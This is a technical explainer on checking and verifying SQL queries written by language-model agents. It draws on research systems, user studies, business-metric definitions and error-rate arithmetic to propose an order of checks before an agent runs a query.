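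The model also generates an answer contract, which describes the expected answer, including details such as its columns and whether it needs grouping or a limit. VeriPIE keeps an item only if it appears in more than half of the samples. For the manager's question, a contract might require a single count, and both A and B would meet it. If most samples contain the same misreading of the question, that misreading can end up in the contract.

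VeriPIE next groups candidates that return the same result on the real database. It then uses SpotIt+ to search for small databases, with at most two rows per table, on which members of a group return different results. If no customer in the shop has yet placed two qualifying orders, A and B start in the same group, and a two-row search can separate them. But VeriPIE mainly favours the largest group, so A can still be chosen if the model tends to omit DISTINCT.

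Jha and colleagues compared VeriPIE with other systems, running them all on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On Spider, VeriPIE reached 72.05% test-suite accuracy, while DeepEye, the system it builds on, reached 65.67%. DIN-SQL, an older method, reached 71.86%, answering two fewer questions correctly than VeriPIE. On BIRD, VeriPIE scored 68.90% and DeepEye 68.45%.

Most of the gain over DeepEye on Spider came from more varied candidates. With the same candidates, grouping by results alone scored 71.28%, so the structural and bounded checks together added 0.77 points, or eight of 1,034 questions. Plan repair added three questions. Each figure comes from a single run, and differences this small could change in another. Jha and colleagues see the checks' main value in giving reviewers concrete disagreements to examine, and don't claim that the checks establish what the user meant.

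### Probes and rules in PV-SQL

*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) tries to prevent errors by letting the model run up to five small exploratory queries, or probes, on the database before it writes its main query. In the paper's example, a user asks about customers in California, and a probe shows that the database stores the state as "CA". In the shop, a probe could reveal that finished orders have the status "complete" or "shipped" instead of "completed", in which case every candidate so far would return 0. Probes read real data, so the agent needs permission to run them before anyone has checked its main query.

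After the model writes the query, PV-SQL applies ten rules that link words in the question to features of the SQL. For example, "top 3" requires ORDER BY and LIMIT 3, and "average" requires AVG. If the query breaks a rule, the model receives the error and tries again, up to five times. The rules rarely raise false alarms; 99.39% of BIRD's reference queries satisfy every rule their questions trigger.

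They also miss many errors. They require only a COUNT for "how many", and they require DISTINCT only if the question contains a word such as "unique" or "different". The manager's question has no such word, so both A and B pass. Even if the manager had asked about "different customers", the rule would only check that DISTINCT appears in the SELECT clause, so SELECT DISTINCT COUNT(*) would pass and still return 2 for Ada.

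With GPT-4o, PV-SQL scored 65.12% on BIRD, compared with 60.43% for the best of seven other methods. Without probes it scored 62.13%, and without rule-based repair 61.80%. When Tian and Zhang replaced the rules with a language model that extracted the requirements and checked the query, the score fell to 59.13%, lower than with no repair. This is compatible with Richardson's finding that models are useful judges, because his judges only scored queries, whereas a false alarm in PV-SQL makes the model rewrite a query that may have been correct.

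Tian and Zhang also had GPT-4o classify the failures on BIRD, after checking 100 of its classifications by hand and finding 88 correct. PV-SQL reduced errors about the contents of the database by 42% and errors in writing the SQL by 19%. It reduced misreadings of the question by only 6%, which Tian and Zhang attribute to ambiguity in the questions.

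## Asking the user to choose between readings

Suppose two managers both ask the shop's agent, "How many customers placed a completed order over 100?" One wants customers with at least one completed order over 100, and the other wants customers whose completed orders total more than 100, which is what candidate E counts. The agent has the same words, schema and data both times, so any check that uses only those will give the same result for candidate B, and that result will be wrong for one of the managers. Comparing B with E doesn't help, because they differ whichever one the manager wants.

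Klopfenstein and colleagues consider two queries defensible for BIRD's question about male patients with Behcet's disease. One counts examinations, which would suit someone measuring the hospital's workload. The other counts distinct patients, which would suit someone who wants to know how many people were affected. The wording "how many male patients" favours counting patients, but it doesn't show why the person needed the number.

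The possible readings of the benchmark question about the most popular state "in terms of commodities distribution" are more evenly balanced. If Ohio has three records of 10 units each and Texas has one record of 100 units, a query that counts records returns Ohio, while a query that adds up units returns Texas.

People often leave such details open. CoSQL contains 2,459 conversations in which users asked SQL experts to write queries for them. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) reports that 31.9% of these conversations included a request whose meaning needed clarifying.

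### Showing rows instead of SQL

Someone who can't read SQL can usually still work out the right answer for a handful of rows. An agent can therefore run its candidate queries on a small database where their results differ, and ask the user which result is correct. In the popular-state example, the four records above are enough, and the user only has to choose between Ohio and Texas.

For the shop, the agent might show the manager these completed orders, together with the original question:

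| Customer | Order total |
|---|---|
| Ada | 150 |
| Ada | 200 |
| Ada | 300 |
| Ben | 60 |
| Ben | 60 |

The possible answers are 1, 2, 3 and "none of these". Candidate A returns 3 because it counts Ada's orders. B returns 1 because it counts only Ada. E returns 2 because it also counts Ben, whose two orders add up to 120. A manager who picks 1 gives evidence against both A and E without seeing either query.

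The rows need to be chosen so that different readings return different answers. If Ada had only two orders, A and E would both return 2, and the agent couldn't tell which one a manager who picked 2 meant.

Seeing example rows can also help users notice points they never considered. The small database on which B and D give different answers contains one customer, Ada, whose account type is "test". The manager has to decide whether test accounts count in order to say whether the answer should be 1 or 0, and nothing in the original question would have prompted that decision.

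### How APEL chooses its questions

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes APEL, a system that automates this procedure. APEL was designed for labelling training data, so the people who answered it had not asked the original database questions, but an agent could follow the same steps with its own user.

1. A language model writes up to 4,000 queries for the question. APEL groups queries that return the same results on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 largest groups. Each group's share of the queries becomes its prior probability, the starting estimate that it is right.
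2. APEL generates large random databases and picks the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. It then deletes 5% of the rows at a time, trying to keep the database informative, until at most 30 rows remain.
3. The person sees the question, the rows, up to six different results in random order and a "none of the above" option.
4. APEL raises the probability of the candidates that match the answer and lowers the others. It doesn't eliminate any, because people make mistakes.
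5. It asks up to three questions and stops early if one candidate's probability exceeds 90%.

Step 2 needs a measure of uncertainty. APEL uses entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p runs over the candidates' probabilities. H is zero when one candidate is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The expected gain from a question is the current H minus the average H after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

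Suppose half of the model's queries for the shop belong to A's group, 30% to B's (which includes the equivalent C) and 20% to E's. H is then 1.49 bits. The table compares three databases, assuming for simplicity that the manager always answers correctly.

| Completed orders | A | B | E | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada: 150, 200 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ben: 60, 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
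| Ada: 150, 200, 300; Ben: 60, 60 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.49 |

The five-order database wins because each candidate gives a different result on it.

The update in step 4 uses Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the chance of getting the observed answer if that candidate were right. During the study, APEL assumed that a person answers correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an option at random. With four options, a random pick adds 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 to each one. The right answer therefore has a probability of 0.775, and each of the others has 0.075. If the manager picks 1, the update is:

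| Candidate | Prior | Chance of the answer 1 | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | 13% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.775 | 0.2325 | 82% |
| E | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.0150 | 5% |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.285, gives the new probabilities. One answer has moved B well ahead of A, which the model had rated most likely. Since B's 82% is below the threshold, APEL would ask the user again, and a second answer in B's favour on a similar database would raise B to 98%.

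A slip can do as much damage. If the manager clicks 3 by mistake, A rises to 91% and APEL stops with the wrong query. In the study, several people answered most questions, which gave some protection, but an agent usually has one user. Requiring two answers before accepting any candidate would be safer. Even that won't help if the manager misunderstands what the rows mean, because the formula treats mistakes as random. If the manager makes the same mistake on every database, each answer will raise the probability assigned to the wrong query.

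### What non-programmers achieved with APEL

Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students with no SQL experience and no computer science degree to judge 240 questions from Spider. On average, 2.5 students worked on each question, and each student answered 1.84 multiple-choice questions about it, using databases of about eight rows. They chose the right result 72% of the time.

The study then combined their answers, giving less weight to people who often disagreed with the others and with the model. The table shows how often this produced the right query at each of Spider's difficulty levels. The last column shows how often at least one of the model's candidates was right, which is the highest accuracy APEL could have achieved.

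| Difficulty | Model's first choice | APEL with students | Spider's expert annotators | Right query among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The students matched the experts overall and did better on the hard questions. But the comparison somewhat favours APEL, because two of the researchers had set the standard of correctness by answering APEL's questions themselves, correcting 61 of Spider's 240 reference queries as they did so. The Spider paper's corresponding author endorsed the corrections, but the experts had written their queries without APEL's help, and the researchers found errors of the kind that small databases expose well. For example, one reference query was meant to list every singer with their number of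 concerts, but it left out singers who had given none.

The model was OpenAI's Codex, which is now far out of date. A current model's first choice would be better, and its candidates would more often include the right query, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The students' 72% success rate depends less on the model, and it is a reason to be cautious about trusting a single click.

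### Asking in words

A question in plain English is quicker to read than a table. The agent could ask, "Does 'over 100' apply to each order or to the customer's total?" It first has to detect that the phrase has two meanings.

*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a list of seven kinds of ambiguity, with examples, and has it mark the phrases in a user's question that fit any of them. Three kinds concern the database. "Oldest user" could refer to age or registration date, "New York City" may appear in the data as "NYC", and "users by registration date" could call for sorting, grouping or filtering. The other four concern outside knowledge, such as what counts as "after the 2018 World Cup".

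AmbiSQL turns each phrase marked as ambiguous into a multiple-choice question. In one example, a user asks how many drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War "have been ranked 2". The system offers 29 March 1973 and 30 April 1975 as possible dates for the end of the war, and asks which column holds the ranking. The user can skip an irrelevant question or type an answer that isn't on the list. AmbiSQL adds the answers to the request, checks for further ambiguity, and passes the result to a text-to-SQL system. The paper demonstrates this on 40 ambiguous questions but doesn't measure how much the answers improve accuracy.

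A model asked to list ambiguities may stop at the obvious ones. AIR, the system in *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), searches more thoroughly by dividing the work between model calls. One call picks the most likely reading. Another receives that reading and has to find a different one that the user's question also supports. This second step repeats until it finds no more readings or there are five. AIR then writes SQL for each reading, runs the queries on the real database and discards any reading whose result duplicates another's. If several remain, a final call writes a question for the user that includes their results.

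For the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", AIR asks whether the price applies to both. There are two results if it does, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs.

Yin and colleagues tested AIR on AMBROSIA, a benchmark with 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous test questions. They compared AIR with IntentRL, a model that was trained on the same benchmark and always writes five queries. The figures are for AIR running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

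| Share of questions | AIR | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|
| All expected readings found, with the full database in the prompt | 75.8% | 82.3% |
| All expected readings found, with only the schema in the prompt | 70.1% | 66.4% |
| Exactly the expected readings, with the full database | 49.1% | 20.2% |
| More results than expected, with the full database | 33.0% | 76.4% |

The last row matters most to users because every superfluous reading can lead to an unnecessary question. Some of AIR's errors are debatable. For a venue that can "accommodate 500 people", AIR's reading was a capacity of at least 500, while the benchmark's reading was exactly 500. On AmbiQT, a benchmark whose ambiguity comes from overlapping columns and tables, AIR found every expected reading for only 43.9% of questions. It also took about 40 seconds per question, over half of it spent looking for alternative readings. Yin and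 colleagues did not test whether people understood the questions AIR wrote.

AIR's test for duplicates suits a one-time answer, because a difference between two queries that doesn't show in today's data won't change that answer. An agent writing a saved report should instead look for a database on which the queries return different results. This would also avoid running several unapproved queries on the live system.

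Another weakness of questions in words is that they settle what the user meant but don't test the SQL. A manager who confirms that "over 100" applies to each order rules out E but not A, because A's fault is a missing DISTINCT rather than an ambiguous phrase in the question. The five-order table tests both the user's meaning and the SQL. An agent could ask in words first, since that is easier for the user, and then confirm the chosen query with one small table.

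### Do people notice a wrong query?

Many systems show the user the SQL or an explanation of it and expect them to object if it is wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied this approach with 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Each did 12 tasks from BIRD. Ten participants wrote the SQL by hand. The other ten used a commercial interface based on GPT-4o, which displayed its SQL in an editor where they could check and change it.

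The interface cut the time per task by 31%, but its users answered 46% of the tasks correctly, compared with 64% for people who wrote their own SQL. With ten people in each group, chance could explain the gap (p = 0.08). Part of the gap came from one session in which the system kept timing out, and without it the interface users scored 50%. The study doesn't prove that the interface made people less accurate, but it provides no evidence that reading the generated SQL protected them from its errors.

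Queries that ran without error and returned a plausible result accounted for 34 of the interface users' 65 wrong answers. In one task, users had to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten users submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and Abigail Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Showing them two rows, one for an Adam Smith and one for Douglas Adams, would have made the mistake hard to miss. Participants' positive remarks during a task didn't reliably predict a correct answer. The tasks also came with hints that named the right columns, so real questions would probably be harder to check.

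Better explanations help in some designs. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe an earlier study of SQLucid, which links each part of an English explanation to the matching part of the query and lets users edit it. Its users completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% for users of two older tools. But in another study they describe, people were not significantly more accurate with step-by-step explanations, diagrams or a dialogue than when they simply edited the SQL. Participants liked the dialogue least, and it often introduced new errors.

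Users seem to learn more from seeing alternative queries side by side than from seeing one query explained. Chan and colleagues built a system that has GPT-4o write up to 50 queries, groups them by result, and suggests yes-or-no choices about parts of the SQL to narrow them down quickly. Of the 12 people who tried it, all of whom knew some SQL, four said they hadn't realised a question was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One of them noticed only then that films "lasting two hours" could mean exactly two hours or longer. Five found a query they considered more useful than the one they had intended. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much better people do this way, but it shows that users may settle on what they want only while choosing. An agent should therefore record their final choice as well as their original words.

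### When asking fails

The right query may not be among the options. Seven of the 12 people in the PleaSQLarify study couldn't find their own reading in at least one task, though they reached another result they were happy with. In the APEL study, all the candidate queries were wrong for 12% of the questions. Some questions have no right query. For example, one Spider question asks which recording company was founded earliest, but the database records only when each orchestra was founded.

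A "none of these" option is essential, and the agent has to act when the user chooses it. In APEL's formula, that choice usually has little effect. If every candidate's result is on the list, all the candidates make "none of these" equally unlikely, so choosing it leaves their probabilities unchanged. An agent should instead ask the user what the result ought to be and why, then write new candidate queries that fit the explanation.

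People also misjudge the results, especially when checking them requires arithmetic. One APEL question required adding 170,115 and 50,456. Other questions were ambiguous. One asked how many friends Kyle had, but the database contained two Kyles, so the students answering it had to guess. Users would know which Kyle they meant, so they may make fewer mistakes with their own questions, but the study didn't test this.

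Some of the students found the work boring and said they wouldn't do it again. A batch of 30 questions took them one to two hours, or two to four minutes per question, which is a long time for a manager who expects an answer at once. But asking fewer questions can lower accuracy. In a simulation where every answer was correct, APEL raised accuracy from 72% to 81% with one question and to 91% with up to three. The agent can make the questions easier on the manager by keeping tables small, choosing easy numbers and never asking about matters the company has already settled, such as whether test accounts count as customers.

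An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. Another language model can't take the user's place, because it would have to guess from the same words. If the result is only for the manager to read, the agent can report both numbers with their meanings: one customer placed a single order over 100, and two spent more than 100 in total. If the next step depends on a single number, the agent can stop and leave the question and its rows for the user to answer in the morning. Alrashed and colleagues point out that declining to answer at least alerts the user that the request may need rewording.

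## Checking against written business definitions

Some definitions, such as whether test accounts count as customers, are the same no matter who is asking. A company can settle these once, write them down and have its agent apply them to every query. The user then has to decide only what is specific to their own question.

### What a definition settles

Suppose the shop's manager asks, "What were our sales in January?" The answer depends on which orders count, what one row of the data represents, which date places an order in January, and how the shop treats tax, refunds and foreign currency. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) gives the example of service revenue at a group of car dealers, which is the total customers paid for labour and parts, counting only retail customers, closed repair orders, posted lines and active dealers. The table has one row per line of a repair order, so a query that counts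 repair orders must count distinct order numbers, just as candidate B counts distinct customers.

Reasonable definitions of the same metric can differ. Shopify's *Sales reports* includes unpaid orders in total sales, leaves out test and cancelled orders, and subtracts a return on the date of the return. Lebesgue, an analytics tool for the same shops, subtracts the return from the month of the original order. If a customer orders on 3 March and returns the goods on 3 April, Lebesgue lowers sales for March and Shopify lowers sales for April. Lebesgue argues that its rule is better for judging advertising and Shopify's is better for financial reporting.

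Definitions also change. According to Shopify's *Return mutation will update sales* (2024), returns began to reduce sales in February 2024 when they were created rather than when they were refunded, at least for merchants outside the Plus plan. In July 2025, Shopify changed the default again for most merchants, so that new returns wait for a separate processing step. A saved query written for the 2023 rule could still run without error after both changes but give a figure that doesn't follow the current rule.

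### Conformance to a definition

To calculate January sales, the shop needs an order date, ordered_on, and a table refunds(order_id, amount, refunded_on). An agent might write this query:

```sql
-- Candidate G
SELECT
  (SELECT COALESCE(SUM(total), 0) FROM orders
   WHERE status = 'completed'
     AND ordered_on >= '2026-01-01' AND ordered_on < '2026-02-01')
- (SELECT COALESCE(SUM(amount), 0) FROM refunds
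   WHERE refunded_on >= '2026-01-01' AND refunded_on < '2026-02-01');
```

COALESCE replaces a missing sum with zero. The table uses figures from Zhu and colleagues' example to compare G with the two definitions of January sales they contrast. The manager runs the report at the end of February.

| Database | Refund counts when issued | Refund counts in month of sale | Candidate G |
|---|---|---|---|
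| January order for 100, no refund | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same order, 20 refunded in February | 100 | 80 | 100 |

If the shop has approved the month-of-sale rule, G is wrong, as the second row shows.

Zhu and colleagues say that a query q conforms to a definition if

q(D) = M(D) for every legal database D,

where M(D) is the amount that the definition gives on D. This resembles query equivalence, except that a program computing M replaces the second query. The program takes the reporting period as an input, so one definition can check January, February or any other month, and the company doesn't need an approved query for each.

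M also needs a version of the definition and a knowledge cutoff. Events recorded after the cutoff don't count, so a refund recorded in March stays in the database but doesn't affect a report on what the shop knew in February. The version matters because a user may deliberately ask for last year's figure under last year's rule, in which case an old query is still correct even though the company has changed the definition.

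To be legal here, a database must satisfy more than key constraints. A refund can't exceed what the customer had paid by that date, and a cancelled sale can't receive payments. Zhu and colleagues point out that the refund limit involves several tables, so a CHECK rule in SQLite can't express it. Their checker therefore tests each database for legality separately. They also tried the generator ParSEval on eight queries with these rules. It produced malformed or unsupported dates and settled none of the queries within two seconds each.

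Business definitions also need a rule for when to round. If a shop converts three one-cent sales to another currency at a rate of 1/2, it gets 3 cents by rounding each half cent up, but 2 cents by rounding only the total.

As with equivalence, a single legal counterexample disproves conformance, but passing tests don't prove it.

### Testing queries after a definition changes

Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on 32 revisions, each with an old and a new version of one metric. Twenty-six changed the metric's meaning, for example through a different tax or refund rule. The other six changed only the documentation or an unrelated metric. Two small models running locally, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, wrote a query for each version. The researchers compared every old query with both versions and every new query with the new one, giving 192 query-definition pairs.

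Each query was then run on 381 small legal databases. In 144 pairs, the query didn't conform to the definition. In 36, it agreed with the definition on every database, and the other 12 stayed unresolved. In 63 of the 144, the query still gave the right answer on the current data, so rerunning the report and checking its total would not have revealed the fault.

Of the 64 old queries, 56 failed the new definition. The meaning had changed for only 52 of the 64, so at least four queries must have been wrong from the start. In an earlier pilot, the most common mistake involved NULL. When a month had no refunds, the sum of refunds was NULL, so subtracting it gave NULL, and a COALESCE around the whole subtraction then reported sales of zero. Candidate G avoids this by applying COALESCE to each sum.

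Running every query on hundreds of databases would be slow, so the researchers compared two ways of choosing eight from a pool of 81. Both started with the current data. The generic method took the other seven in a fixed order. The guided method used a list of differences that test data ought to expose, such as a refund in a later month or a sale with tax, and chose databases to cover as many of them as possible. Neither method took the query into account. The table shows how many of the 144 faulty pairs each method caught.

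| Databases run | Generic order | Guided order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 99 | 118 |
| 4 | 113 | 129 |
| 8 | 127 | 137 |

With eight databases, guided tests caught 6.9 percentage points more faults (95% interval: 2.1 to 13.6). The ten extra faults came from seven of the 32 revisions, including four from a single revision. Choosing and running the eight tests took about half a second per query.

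The guided method gave differences caused by the changed rule four times as much weight as other differences, but the extra weight did not help it catch more faults. It still caught 137 with equal weights, and also when its scoring ignored the old version. The gain came from covering the whole definition, which makes sense if many mistakes concern rules that never changed. An agent can therefore test a saved query against the current definition without working out what changed in the revision.

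No method rejected any of the 36 agreeing pairs, but the design guaranteed this, since those pairs had already agreed on every database in the pool. Language models can wrongly reject such pairs. In the pilot, the same two models were given a simple prompt and 33 pairs that agreed on every test, and one rejected 29 and the other 32. A more careful prompt cut one model's false rejections to one, but that model then caught only 68 of 104 faulty pairs, while eight guided databases caught 101.

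The alarming rate of three faulty pairs in four shouldn't be applied to a company's own agent, because the models were small and the researchers wrote the schema, definitions and test databases themselves. They also supplied a formula for currency conversion because, during development, nearly every query had lost fractions through SQLite's whole-number division. Every query returned a single amount of money, so the study doesn't cover reports with several rows or columns. Four of the 144 faults appeared only on databases outside the pool of 81, and there may be others that none of the 381 databases exposed.

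### Reading the query for required parts

A simpler method is to check the SQL without running it. Pillai's system, GROUND, looks for the filters, joins and distinct counts that the business definition requires. If any are missing, the model gets a list of the faults and up to three chances to correct the query.

GROUND returned the right values for all 40 questions about vehicle safety in the United States, compared with 68% for the same model with only the definitions in its prompt. Much of that gap probably arose because only GROUND received the rules on which manufacturer's data each user may see. GROUND also used about 60% more tokens. A check like this can't show the user a database that exposes the mistake, and it might accept a required filter that has no effect because of an OR elsewhere in the query.

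### Compiling the query from the definition

If a definition is already executable, the agent may not need to write SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business terms and database tables. The agent picks a metric, filters and groupings from the layer, and ordinary software compiles them into SQL. Zhu and colleagues recommend this approach whenever a trusted layer fully covers the request. They intend their own method for existing SQL and for questions that combine data in ways the layer doesn't support.

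*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) tests a strict version of this idea on an insurance database. One question asks for the premiums and losses on each policy sold by agent 2, along with the policy holder. The same table records who sold a policy and who holds it, and only a role code distinguishes them. A query that omits the code returns a plausible list containing the wrong people. The system's model can only quote phrases from the question and choose among approved concepts and ways to join the tables. The compiler adds the role codes and calculates each total separately before joining the results, so the join can't duplicate rows and inflate the totals.

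#### Databases that vary the number of rows

Ai built test databases to check for this kind of multiplication. Each adds rows, such as another role for the same person, that should not change the fact the user asked about. In one example, the correct query returns 2 before and after the change, but a query with a faulty join returns 2 before and 3 after, much as candidate A's count rises with Ada's second order.

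Eight of nine deliberately unsafe queries changed their results on these databases, while four safe ones did not. The ninth returned the same result, but a separate check of its SQL caught it. Such databases can expose only the mistakes their author thought of.

#### What the comparison showed

Ai compared the system with a baseline in which the model received the table definitions and wrote the SQL directly. Both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna, and each answered 38 questions three times.

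| Outcome | Model writes SQL | Compiler writes SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right on all three runs | 21 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Questions right at least once | 31 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Runs with a wrong answer | 29 of 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Runs judged right only on this data | 7 of 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Runs refused | 0 of 114 | 1 of 114 |

The compiled system also received a model of the business that the baseline never saw, so the results don't show how much compilation itself contributed. It could retry once after a refusal and did so in ten runs. Ai developed the compiler while looking at these questions and removed six others after seeing the outputs, mostly because of faults in the references or incompatibilities with SQLite. With all 44 questions included, the compiled system was right on every run for 38 and the baseline for 22. GPT-4o judged the cases that a direct comparison of results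 couldn't settle.

The system refuses a plan that leaves out a metric the user asked for. It also refuses if the business model has no approved route between two concepts, even when the tables could be joined, or if the compiler has no rule for changing what one row represents as the query requires. Ai built the system around this benchmark, so its one refusal in 114 runs doesn't indicate how often a company's own users would get one.

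In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026), who work for dbt Labs, tested the company's semantic layer on 11 questions from the same insurance benchmark. Two language models using the layer got every run right on the eight questions it covered and failed on the other three. They scored 72.7% overall, compared with 64.5% when writing SQL directly. After the team added three data models, the layer covered all 11 questions. Scores with the layer rose to 98.2% and 100%, while direct SQL scores rose to 90.0% and 84.1%.

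### When to compile and when to check

*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) compared compiled definitions with written ones that carried the same information. The test used a payments database in which NULL in a fee rule means "applies to everything", so ordinary SQL comparisons wrongly drop the rule. Ye compiled the definitions into two views, which are stored queries that other queries can read like tables. The views covered only 53% of the hard questions, but they gave the right answer to all 176 of those.

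Agents that looked up the written definitions and wrote their own SQL answered between 55% and 77% of all the hard questions, depending on the model. On the 176 questions that the views covered, the weakest model scored 39 points lower than the views and the strongest only 5 points lower. Agents included every required condition of the fee rule in 39% to 98% of cases when they had a tool to look up one rule at a time, but in only 3% to 9% when the same information was in a long prompt.

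It therefore makes sense to compile frequently requested metrics and let the agent write SQL from the definitions for the rest. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) combines both approaches within a single query. Its compiler handles filters, groupings and declared joins, but the agent has to add window functions and most subqueries itself. The compiler can't guarantee that those parts are correct, so the finished query still needs checking.

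### Approval, upkeep and choice

A definition is useful for checking only the points it covers. The shop's definition of a customer, for instance, doesn't specify how to read the manager's "over 100". An agent should notice when it lacks a definition it needs, but even strong models sometimes don't. When Pillai asked for a year-over-year change that no approved metric covered, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula on all three runs.

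Somebody also has to approve each definition. The AI company Anthropic (2026) tried having a model generate definitions from tables and old queries. The results looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities they were supposed to remove, and Anthropic's agent did worse with them than with a smaller set written by people. Anthropic now lets the model draft the documentation while a person is responsible for the definition. Ye's definitions include notes that are useful to that person, marking where the source manual left the meaning open and the author had to choose a reading.

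Keeping written definitions up to date probably takes more work than most companies expect. Anthropic saw its agent's accuracy on test questions fall from about 95% to about 65% in a month as its instructions went out of date. It now flags any change to the reporting tables that doesn't also update the instructions. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, note that the company's data models can change several times a day, and that an agent using a week-old copy confidently gives wrong answers. They track the share of questions that go through the approved definitions, because a drop usually means that instructions are out of date or that people have started asking about something new.

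*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps hand-written SQL for its important metrics and continuously compares its agent's results with the results of that SQL. Such tests can mislead if people start writing definitions to pass them. Kim and colleagues warn that descriptions can gradually turn into hints about known questions, which raises the test score without helping with new ones.

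The agent can choose the wrong definition even when every definition is perfect. If a customer places an order for 100 in January and hasn't paid yet, sales are 100 and receipts are 0. A query for receipts may conform to the definition of receipts on every legal database and still be wrong for a manager who asked about sales. Anthropic reports that its agent's most common failure, by far, is matching a phrase such as "revenue" to the wrong table or metric. Compilation doesn't prevent this, because the model still chooses the definition. The agent can at least show the manager its choice by giving the definition with the number, for example "January sales before tax, with refunds counted in the month of the sale".

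## Deciding whether the agent may run the query

Once an agent has written a candidate query, it can run it, ask the user a question or decline to answer. No single check is enough to decide between these. Some checks need a reference query that may not exist, and those that use only the question accept many wrong queries. Some take a fraction of a second and others most of a minute, so the agent should start with the fastest checks and stop as soon as one gives a firm result.

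### An order for the checks

1. **Parse the query and resolve its names.** Every table and column must exist, and the statement must only read data. If it fails, the agent returns the error to the model. If it passes, the agent may go on to the next check, but not yet run the query.
2. **Look for an approved query or definition.** If an approved query answers exactly this question, the agent runs that one instead. If an approved definition covers the metric, the agent compiles the query from it or tests the candidate against it. If the question depends on a business term that nobody has defined, the agent asks, because no later step can supply the definition.
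3. **Try to refute the candidate.** If there is a reference, the agent compares the two queries with a fast random search such as An and Rigger's SQLWitness. When the results differ on a legal database, the agent does not run the candidate. It gives the model the counterexample, or shows it to a person if the reference looks wrong.
4. **Search small databases, then attempt a proof.** If a prover succeeds, the agent may run the candidate wherever it could have run the reference. A completed search that finds no difference is weaker evidence, perhaps enough for a draft that someone will check.
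5. **Without a reference, compare independent candidates.** The agent has another developer's model translate the question and looks for a database on which the two queries differ. If it finds one, it shows the user the rows. If not, it passes the candidate to a verifier that needs only the question.
6. **Run, ask or abstain.** The choice depends on how likely the candidate is to be right and how much a wrong answer would cost.

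Suppose the shop has approved candidate C for a report and wants it rewritten to use the customers table. The agent first writes A, but the search in step 3 finds that A and C differ when a customer has two orders. The agent then writes B. The search finds no difference between B and C, and a prover shows that they agree as long as the foreign key holds, so the agent may run B.

The agent should record the question, both queries, who approved C, the constraints behind the proof, and the versions of the prover and the database system. If someone later drops the foreign key, the record shows which answers to check again. The agent should also record the largest size completed in a bounded search and, for a comparison of candidates, which models wrote them. Venkat and Anjali, whose company Numberz.ai sells a database agent, label every warning or refusal with the name of the check that caused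 it. A user can do more with "these two columns share few values" than with a low score.

That message comes from a test that takes little compute and could be added to step 1. The test flags a join when fewer than 85% of the distinct values on each side have a match on the other. Venkat and Anjali planted 60 bad joins in correct answers, and the test caught them all. But among the answers their agent wrote for BIRD, 46.8% of those with a flagged join were still correct, so the agent should inspect a flagged join before it refuses the query.

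### What passes the gate

Most new questions have no reference, so the decision often rests on a verifier's error rates. In the BIRD portion of the benchmark by Alrashed and colleagues, 41.26% of the generated queries counted as wrong. Synthetic execution, which runs a candidate on small databases invented by a model, had a false acceptance rate of 0.567 on BIRD and a false rejection rate of 0.286. For 100 queries, those rates give:

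| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 41.3 | 58.7 | 100 |
| Accepted | 23.4 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Rejected | 17.9 | 16.8 | 34.7 |

About 65 queries pass, and 36% of those are wrong. The check lowers the error rate by only five percentage points, and almost half of the queries it refuses are correct.

If w is the share of candidates that are wrong, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then

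share of accepted queries that are wrong = wa / (wa + (1 − w)(1 − r)).

To reduce that share to 5% with the same w and r, a verifier could accept at most about 5% of wrong queries, instead of 57%.

A better generator makes the accepted queries safer but the check less worthwhile. If only 10 of 100 candidates were wrong and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, 8% of the accepted queries would be wrong, but the check would stop about four wrong queries and refuse 26 correct ones. Those rates might change, though, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

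The 36% also depends on the benchmark's faulty labels, and the true share could be far lower. If only 30 of the 100 candidates were really wrong (an assumed figure) and the corrected rates from Alrashed and colleagues (0.412 for false acceptance and 0.042 for false rejection) applied to BIRD, 79 candidates would pass and 16% of those would be wrong.

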